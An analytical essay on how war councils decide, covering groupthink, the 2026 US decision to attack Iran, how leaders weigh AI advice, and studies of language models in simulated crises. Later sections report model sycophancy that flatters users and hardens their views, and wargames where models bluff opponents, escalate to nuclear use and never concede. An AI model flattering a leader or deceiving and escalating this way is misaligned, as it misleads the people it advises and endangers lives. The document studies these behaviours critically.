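The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that close groups can make worse decisions than their members would expect. He attributed this to groupthink, in which members want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. His best-known example is President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, a failed attack on Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, opposed the plan in writing but said little in the meetings, which he later regretted.

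Janis selected mostly disasters and then looked for signs of groupthink in them, so he could not show how often a united group decides well. Later laboratory studies found mixed support for his theory. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis had not seen, and concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had thought more about their political position than about group harmony. Advisers may stay silent in a meeting because they want to agree or because they have correctly guessed that the leader has already decided.

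Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested groups more directly in 2022. They looked at three tendencies that can make people more hawkish:

- People value an offer less because an enemy made it.
- They assume that an enemy who caused harm meant to cause it.
- They take risks to avoid a certain loss, as in the prospect theory example.

In three large experiments, groups showed these biases just as strongly as individuals. It made no significant difference whether a leader decided after discussion or the members decided together, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. The participants were members of the public without staff or intelligence reports, so a real war council might do better. But a prime minister can't assume that colleagues will correct a bias they all share.

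### The decision to attack Iran, February 2026

On 11 February 2026, Netanyahu spent about an hour in the White House Situation Room trying to persuade Trump to join an attack on Iran. The main account of what followed comes from Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan of The New York Times, who interviewed people on condition of anonymity for a book. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* reprints part of their account. The White House kept the meeting small to prevent leaks. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, attended with Hegseth, General Caine, CIA director John Ratcliffe, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the talks with Iran, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, also attended. Vice President JD Vance was in Azerbaijan and could not get back in time.

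Netanyahu said that Israel and the United States could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. Iran would then be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, he said, and would probably do little harm to American interests nearby. He added that Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, would help stir up protests, and that Kurdish fighters might cross into Iran from Iraq. The Israelis also showed a video of people who could lead the country afterwards. When the Americans asked about the risks, Netanyahu answered that waiting was riskier, because Iran would build more missiles and protect its nuclear programme better. Trump told him, "Sounds good to me." In terms of prospect theory, Netanyahu was presenting inaction as a loss.

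American analysts worked overnight on the plan, and two senior intelligence officials briefed Trump's advisers the next day. They divided it into four parts and judged that the United States could achieve two of them. The table compares their assessment with the situation six months later, as Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) describes it, based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

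| Part of the plan | American assessment, 12 February | Position in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | Achievable | Khamenei was dead and his son Mojtaba had succeeded him |
| Cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours | Achievable | Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| Start a popular uprising | Detached from reality | The Revolutionary Guards still controlled the country |
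| Install a secular government | Detached from reality | The Islamic Republic remained in power |

Ratcliffe called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Rubio agreed in stronger language. When Trump asked Caine for his opinion, Caine said of the Israelis, "They oversell, and their plans are not always well-developed," according to The Indian Express' *How Trump pushed the US into Israel’s bid for ‘regime change’*. Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", though it was unclear whether he meant the Israelis or the Iranians. He remained interested in the two achievable parts.

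The analysts were right about the uprising but underestimated Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. But dividing the plan also made it easier to approve. In Netanyahu's version, the killing and the bombing were supposed to bring down the government, so a lasting victory depended on the parts the analysts had rejected. Without those parts, Trump had to consider what a surviving Iranian government would do next.

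Days before the attack, he called in Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and asked whether a full-scale attack was right. She warned that killing the supreme leader could bring in an even harder-line government, and that Iran would probably try to close the strait and strike American forces and allies across the region, Ynet reports.

Trump's advisers were divided, but few of them argued against him:

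- **Hegseth** was the strongest supporter. He thought a confrontation was inevitable and preferred it sooner.
- **Vance** wanted no strikes at all. He warned Trump of regional chaos, heavy casualties, a disrupted oil trade and a betrayal of voters who had expected no new wars.
- **Rubio** doubted that Iran would agree to a deal but preferred continued pressure to a full-scale war. He didn't try to talk Trump out of it.
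- **Caine** described the risks, above all to stocks of munitions, without saying what Trump should do.
- **Wiles** worried about petrol prices and the midterm elections, but did not think it was her role to object to a military decision in front of others.

In late February, American and Israeli intelligence learned that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground and in daylight. The meeting gave supporters of an attack a deadline. Meanwhile, Iran had rejected an American offer of free nuclear fuel.

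Trump called a final meeting in the Situation Room on 26 February and asked everyone for a view. By then most of them had settled their positions, according to Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran*. Vance repeated that he was against the operation but said he would support Trump's decision. Rubio said they should not go ahead if the aim was regime change, but that damaging Iran's missile forces was achievable. Caine again listed the risks. "I think we need to do it," Trump said. He gave the order from Air Force One the next day, and the attack began on 28 February.

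CNN published a less flattering account of the advisers a week into the war. Cancryn (2026), in *Vance, Rubio and others in Trump's inner circle preached caution on Iran*, reported that Vance and others put up little resistance once they thought war was inevitable. Vance had not wanted a war, but in both accounts, once he concluded that Trump would attack anyway, he argued for doing it quickly and with great force, to win sooner and lose fewer Americans.

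Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, who had reasons to protect themselves or their allies once the war became unpopular. Vance has also been careful in public. In November he called the attack Trump's decision and would not say whether he would have ordered it, according to *US Vice President Vance declines to say he would have ordered* (Erickson and Bogage, 2026).

Groupthink explains only part of this. The group examined Netanyahu's plan, ridiculed half of it and heard serious objections, but only Vance would tell Trump not to attack. Most of the others left the choice to Trump. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him on the phone how he knew the war would turn out well, Trump said, "Because it always is." He was confident after American commandos had captured Venezuela's president in January without losing anyone.

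The decision also looks like an exception to the results of Jost and his colleagues, because the president escalated even though most of his inner circle had doubts. One exception doesn't disprove an average, and they had warned that their findings might not apply to a leader who is unreceptive to advice. Their method would also have missed the most influential hawk, Netanyahu, because they excluded meetings with foreign leaders and so would not have counted his hour in the Situation Room. Cancryn likewise found that many of the loudest advocates of war were outside the White House.

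### A smaller staff

A large staff usually tests a plan before an American president sees it. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, describes the normal process in *How the National Security Council typically functions* (2026). The deputies of the main departments review the plans, assess the options and usually send a recommendation to the cabinet secretaries and the president. Under both Presidents Bush, the deputies met daily during the wars in Iraq. The National Security Council's staff acts as an honest broker between the State Department and the Pentagon, a role that is harder when the secretary of state is also the national security adviser.

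Trump had cut the National Security Council staff from about 200 people to fewer than 100, according to CNN reporting in Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026). Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had urged him to remove people she considered disloyal. The council's Middle East section shrank from ten people to five, according to NPR figures in IBTimes UK's *Conspiracy Theorist Laura Loomer Helped Thin Trump's Security Council*. The State Department had also lost more than 80 staff from its Middle East bureau and merged its Iran office with the one for Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *State Department has cut jobs with deep expertise in Middle East* (2026) reports that the remaining staff told colleagues nobody heeded their advice, though the department disputes this.

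Former officials told CNN that the smaller council underestimated the threat to the Strait of Hormuz. They also said that the White House kept military planners out of the early discussions, then suddenly told them to move forces to the region. The White House rejects the criticism. Two of the former officials acknowledged that a small council can act faster. Later accounts of Ratcliffe's briefing and Gabbard's warning show that the intelligence agencies played a part in the decision, although Treverton had concluded in March that they had not.

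Trump therefore knew about the danger to the strait without needing a bigger staff to tell him. A bigger staff could have made more difference after the warning, when someone has to work out with the Gulf states how to protect tankers, find spare oil and decide what to do if the strait stays closed for months. A president who sees that work before giving the order has a better idea of the harm the war could do, and has a plan if he goes ahead anyway.

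### The meetings of June and July 2026

The later meetings were about how far to widen a war that had not ended as Trump expected. At a meeting on 29 May, he decided to ask for changes to a draft agreement with Iran, according to Anadolu's *Trump says US to continue 'hard' strikes against Iran amid deal impasse*. On 8 June an American attack helicopter went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump blamed Iran. The United States struck Iranian air defences and radars the next night. Commanders planned those strikes to avoid casualties and leave room for a deal, according to Israel National News' *Trump convenes meeting to debate major new strikes on Iran* (2026).

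On 10 June Trump told reporters that American forces would hit Iran hard again that day. Hours later he discussed the plan with his advisers in the Situation Room. One option was a large but short attack intended to change Iran's position in the talks. Trump's public statement had already made restraint look like backing down before the meeting began. Later that month the two countries signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement.

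The truce broke down in July. On 14 July, the fourth day of renewed American strikes around the strait, Trump and his advisers met to consider hitting strategic targets elsewhere in Iran, according to The Yeshiva World's *ESCALATION*, citing Axios. Trump had already threatened Iran's power plants and bridges. Attacking them would have hurt civilians far more than attacking radar sites and missile batteries, and Iran could well have seen it as crossing a new threshold.

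By 24 July, Trump was frustrated that a war he had expected to last weeks still had no end in sight, and some advisers feared for Republicans in the midterm elections (Edelson, *Trump convenes cabinet to decide on escalating Iran strikes*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Why Trump held off on latest Iran escalation threat* (2026), Caine said at that day's meeting that the armed forces could carry out the options but would use up more of their munitions, and Vance argued for diplomacy. Trump then ordered the pause that Cooper, the regional commander, had advised.

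Caine and Vance had given much the same advice in February, but Trump overruled them. By July he had evidence that they were right about the risks. Talks with Iran were also continuing in private. Trump still publicly denied that munitions were short.

Prospect theory doesn't predict this sequence very well. It might have led us to expect Trump to protect his gains after the success in Venezuela, and to gamble on a bigger attack by July, when 18 Americans were dead and his approval ratings were at their lowest. Instead, he gambled in February and held back in July. Netanyahu's warning about the risks of waiting could explain February, and Trump may have thought he still had more to lose in July. But both explanations rely on a reference point chosen after the event.

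Audience costs seem to have been small as well. ABC News called the July decision the latest of several times Trump had threatened force and then stepped back. Voters had more obvious reasons to be angry, such as higher prices and the war itself. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, after Democrats campaigned partly on Trump's handling of the war. His handling of the war could include the threats he didn't carry out, but the election result is poor evidence that voters wanted him to escalate.

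Two days after the election, Trump and his advisers considered new strikes, continued economic pressure or a deal with large concessions to Iran (Ravid, 2026, *Trump meets with national security team, says Iran war decision coming "soon"*). In early December he was still waiting for Iran to make the next move. Fakti.bg's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War* quotes him as calling any electoral damage "a small price".

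### No sign of AI in the room

None of these accounts mentions AI advice at any of the meetings. They describe participants relying on briefings, a video, one another and Trump's instincts. AI may still have influenced what the participants heard. The analysts who assessed Netanyahu's plan overnight could have used a language model to search files or draft text, and a reporter's source in the Situation Room might not have known. American forces did use AI to find and rank targets once the war began.

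Trump asked his intelligence chief, Gabbard, about a full-scale attack, heard her warnings, and ordered the attack a few days later. Better analysis, from a person or a machine, would have had to overcome the same obstacle her warnings faced.

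## How people weigh advice from AI

A warning can change a decision only if the leader gives it some weight. Psychologists measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and then asking them again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister sees a 30% chance that an enemy will answer an air strike by attacking a neighbouring country. An AI system estimates the chance at 10%, and the minister moves to 15%. The weight the minister gives the advice is (15 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if the minister ignored the advice and 1 if the minister adopted it completely.

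Whether a weight of 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the minister and the system are. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the minister's typical error is m and the system's is a, the best weight for the system's advice is m² ÷ (m² + a²). The table assumes the minister's typical error is 10 points.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Minister's error at the best weight | Minister's error at a weight of 0.75 |
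|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 7.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 20 points | 0.2 | 8.9 points | 15.2 points |

If the system is poor, the minister would do better to ignore its advice than to give it a weight of 0.75. Advice also adds little when it is based on the same reports as the minister's own estimate. If the minister and the system are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates reduces the minister's error only from 10 points to 9.7.

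People usually give other people's advice too little weight. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked members of the public to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice and let them revise their guesses. Those who thought the advice came from other people moved 30% of the way toward it on average, while those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45%. The researchers also tested American national security professionals, who relied on the algorithm less than the public did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

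### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and its operators fired, killing both airmen. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A war council would make this error if it did not call up its reserves because its warning system had given no alert. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no recommendation to question.

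Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of aversion from 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

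A better system can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A council that had received good advice from a system for five years would probably be less likely to notice the system's first serious mistake.

### The aircraft experiments

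*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports the largest experiment on how people weigh advice from AI in a military setting. The experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten more. In those ten, the pictures were partly obscured, and participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. In some rounds, they received no advice. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

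People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the factual questions about AI correctly, so the evidence is stronger for beginners than for experts.

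In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
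| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, as a share of all rounds with algorithm advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong, after adjusting for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the algorithm was right, as a share of all rounds with algorithm advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the algorithm into a mistake. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which they needed to do because the cadets were much better at the task. The public did hardly better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer.

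Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their figures for aversion are probably too high. They meant to count only rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, but they counted 1,592 easier rounds. That is about as many as there were with any algorithm advice, since 702 people did five easier rounds each and four of the nine conditions included such advice, which gives about 1,560. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm and the participant already agreed. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

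The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Outside the experiment, extensive testing is a good reason for trust only if the tests resembled the decision at hand.

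The paper suggests that West Point's training, which includes AI, caused the difference, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI had no significant effect of their own in its analysis. The cadets also volunteered for the study, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

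Cadets identifying aircraft face a different task from ministers deciding whether to go to war. The cadets had seconds to decide, a guide to the right answer and no stake in either outcome. Ministers usually have hours or days, but they have no such guide to what the enemy will do next, and they may have already promised voters a particular result.

### Soldiers, senior officers and politicians

Experienced soldiers may tend to be averse to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to assess the recommendations more thoughtfully.

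The participants' caution is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching them. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that Israeli commanders had set the required level of confidence in a target in their rules of engagement. If so, the rules mattered more than an individual operator's scepticism. A war council that approves such rules can cause over-reliance on AI throughout a campaign, even if none of its members is prone to automation bias.

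Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, studied senior officers' trust in AI in *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025). He used a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions of systems with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature affects their trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this study and an earlier survey of cadets that these soldiers trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how armed forces should use and oversee it. These are attitudes towards imagined systems, and an officer who wants strict oversight may still miss a mistake in a well-written memo.

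Ministers have rarely, if ever, taken part in published experiments on AI advice. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of advice or other officials. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information about public services. The politicians often misread it when it contradicted their views, and they relied on those views more when given more evidence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people in the Netherlands followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, but a later experiment with civil servants did not replicate this.

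If politicians treat AI advice the way the Danish politicians treated evidence, an average weight will be misleading. A prime minister might give a weight of 0.9 to a forecast that supports an attack and 0.1 to one that doesn't, and the average of 0.5 would look reasonable.

### When the model agrees with the leader

A language model works from text that includes the leader's question. If a president asks why an enemy will back down after a strike on its ports, the model will probably give reasons why the enemy will back down. The president may also mention a preferred option in the prompt and choose which files the model can read.

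Training can add to the problem because people who score a model's answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, so the training rewards agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update flattered users too much. The company said it had focused too heavily on short-term feedback.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the agreeable model more.

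Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased.

The weight of advice can't measure how much advice raises someone's confidence in an estimate they don't change. If a minister's first estimate is 30%, the model's is also 30%, and the minister keeps that estimate, the formula divides zero by zero. Yet the minister may now hold the estimate with far more confidence and stop looking for other evidence.

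The political scientist Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI could amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Human advisers flatter leaders too, but a president who knows that an aide always agrees can discount the aide's opinion. Participants in Rathje's experiments instead gave more weight to a chatbot that agreed with them, which supports Yarhi-Milo's concern. They were members of the public using models from 2025. Newer models may be less sycophantic, but a leader can still ask a one-sided question.

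In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, answered his opponents by posting a response from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". They had objected when the head of a new investigative agency attended a cabinet meeting, because the agency might one day investigate the government. Gemini's response cited the constitution and the law on government organisation and called the objection sophistry. UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026) reproduces the post, which did not include Lee's question.

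Opposition politicians then put questions to Gemini. One was told that attendance could create a perception of compromised independence, and another that regular attendance was inappropriate, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). The answers do not necessarily contradict each other, since a president may have a legal right to invite an official whose presence still damages public trust. War councils also have to choose which questions to ask, because accurate answers to "May we lawfully attack this port?" and "Will attacking this port widen the war?" can seem to support opposite policies.

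### When the model changes the leader's mind

Models can also move people away from their first opinion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

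Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. But the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Leaders would be harder to persuade than most of these participants, because they know more about the subject and have staff who can check the claims. But staff can only check conversations they know about. A prime minister who talks to a chatbot alone in the evening may arrive at the next day's meeting with a dozen plausible claims and no record of where they came from. Persuasion isn't harmful in itself. If Gabbard had been as persuasive as these models, her warnings about Iran might have had more effect on Trump, though the same skill would also make a model more convincing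 when it was wrong.

### What leaders have asked chatbots

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said that he did not share security-sensitive information and used the answers only as a rough guide. Nothing he disclosed concerned the use of force. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible way to counter a model's tendency to agree, but a public chatbot is less useful in a war because a prime minister who withholds secret intelligence leaves out the facts that matter most.

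Before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. During the dispute over cabinet meetings, his office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. The office restricts its staff's use of generative AI for fear of leaks, as Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* reports.

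The case closest to a decision on force involves Trump and Venezuela. When Elon Musk visited the White House in December 2025, Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. This account comes from TIME (2026), which relied on an unnamed official who was present, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the passage.

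Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro* points out that the account does not show that Trump asked whether to order the operation or that Grok recommended it. Grok's answer may have encouraged him, but he had begun to escalate before he asked. American forces were already attacking boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs, and Trump had confirmed by 15 October that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026).

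American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans celebrated in the streets. Trump concluded that Grok was ingenious. One correct answer to an easy question is very little evidence of that, because Maduro's unpopularity was widely known and a poor system would have given much the same answer as an excellent one. The celebrations did not settle harder questions, such as who would control the army and whether the next government would last. A leader who trusts a chatbot more after an easy success may give its answer too much weight when the question is difficult.

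Trump has not said whether he consulted a chatbot about Iran. In September 2026 he told reporters that he used AI but did not want to say how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes an official asking a chatbot to summarise a complex subject. The minister may give the resulting memo as much weight as advice from a trusted colleague.

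## What language models do in simulated crises

A war council that consults a language model needs to know how readily the model recommends force, as it would with a human adviser. Researchers try to measure this by putting models in simulated crises and recording their choices. In most of these studies the model plays a ruler and gives orders, whereas a council would use it as an adviser.

### How researchers build a crisis

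Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) designed a simulation that others have since reused. Eight copies of one model each govern a fictional country with its own history and aims. On each simulated day, a program gives every copy a description of the world and a list of 27 permitted actions to choose from, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model works out the consequences and writes a summary, which becomes the next day's starting point. The simulation lasts 14 days, and the researchers run it ten times because the same model may choose differently each time.

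Every action has an escalation score. Elbaum and Panter, who adapted the design in 2025, give scores ranging from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Thirty offers of talks would therefore offset one nuclear strike. The score is useful for comparing two versions of the same simulation, but a model with a low average may still have launched a nuclear weapon once, so the worst actions need a separate count.

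### The first results, 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human ratings. Their simulations started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first. According to Elbaum and Panter, none de-escalated over the 14 days. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the sudden escalations. GPT-4-Base escalated most, which suggests that training on human ratings makes a model more restrained. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.

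Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams, by giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the models' choices.

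Escalation is sometimes the right answer, so a model's score needs to be compared with how human players respond to the same crisis. Without that comparison, a high score shows only that the model escalated. None of the later studies described here includes such a comparison.

### Payne's tournament, 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

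Each turn, a model assessed both sides, forecast the opponent's next move, then announced an intention publicly and chose an action secretly. The action did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The 30 available actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each action but not the numbers Payne had assigned to them, which ran from −95 to 1,000.

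The side that took the higher action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright. Each action from nuclear signalling (125) upwards also had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which always raised the action by one to three steps.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Tactical strikes hit military targets, while strategic ones destroy cities.

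| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95%. At least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and there were threats of strategic strikes in 76%. The shared figure of 95% helps explain why the coverage confused threats with use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) begins with threats in 95% of scenarios and later quotes Payne on tactical use in 95% of games.

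Even the paper's figure for nuclear use may be too high. Payne counts every step from 450 upwards, but the steps at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and three such threats came before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The count also includes accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne reports these accidents but still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far.

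A count by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had a 9% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be:

1 − 0.91^31 = 95%

According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or more in at most 11% of its actions.

### Bluffing, threats and concessions

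Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. At escalation levels below 200, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced, and when a game had no deadline it announced restraint.

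Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an action at any nuclear level. After tactical nuclear use or anything more severe, they de-escalated 18% of the time by one count in the paper and 14% by another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a summary for general readers, wrongly gives the 25% figure for tactical use.

No model in the tournament chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

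The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A side that backed down lost territory, and the scoring didn't reward peace, whereas a real leader who makes a concession may save thousands of lives. The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so the game was almost bound to fit Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, which Payne takes the results to support. The rules can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 played by the same ones and stayed restrained while losing all four of its open-ended games against other models.

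Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. This result should worry a war council more than the headline figures, because after a mistake like the German bombing of London in August 1940, the most useful advice may be to contact the enemy and explain.

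### The deadline effect

Payne gave 12 of the 21 games a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for 40 turns. GPT-5.2 led a country six times without a deadline and reached the level of tactical nuclear use once. With a deadline, it reached that level all eight times. Its median highest action rose from 175 on the escalation scale, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between the two gravest threats. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. The average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly differed between games with and without a deadline.

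Payne concludes that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but no absolute limit. Anyone who tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

But the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. One deadline game included a warning that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. In another, leaders who might lose their country were told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario.

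*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that language models went to war more often when they knew when a game would end. Four models played 80 games of the basic version, and 65% ended in war. When the researchers told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. The effect was clearest in Anthropic's Sonnet, which went to war in all 20 of its games with a known end but in only six of its 60 games across the other three versions.

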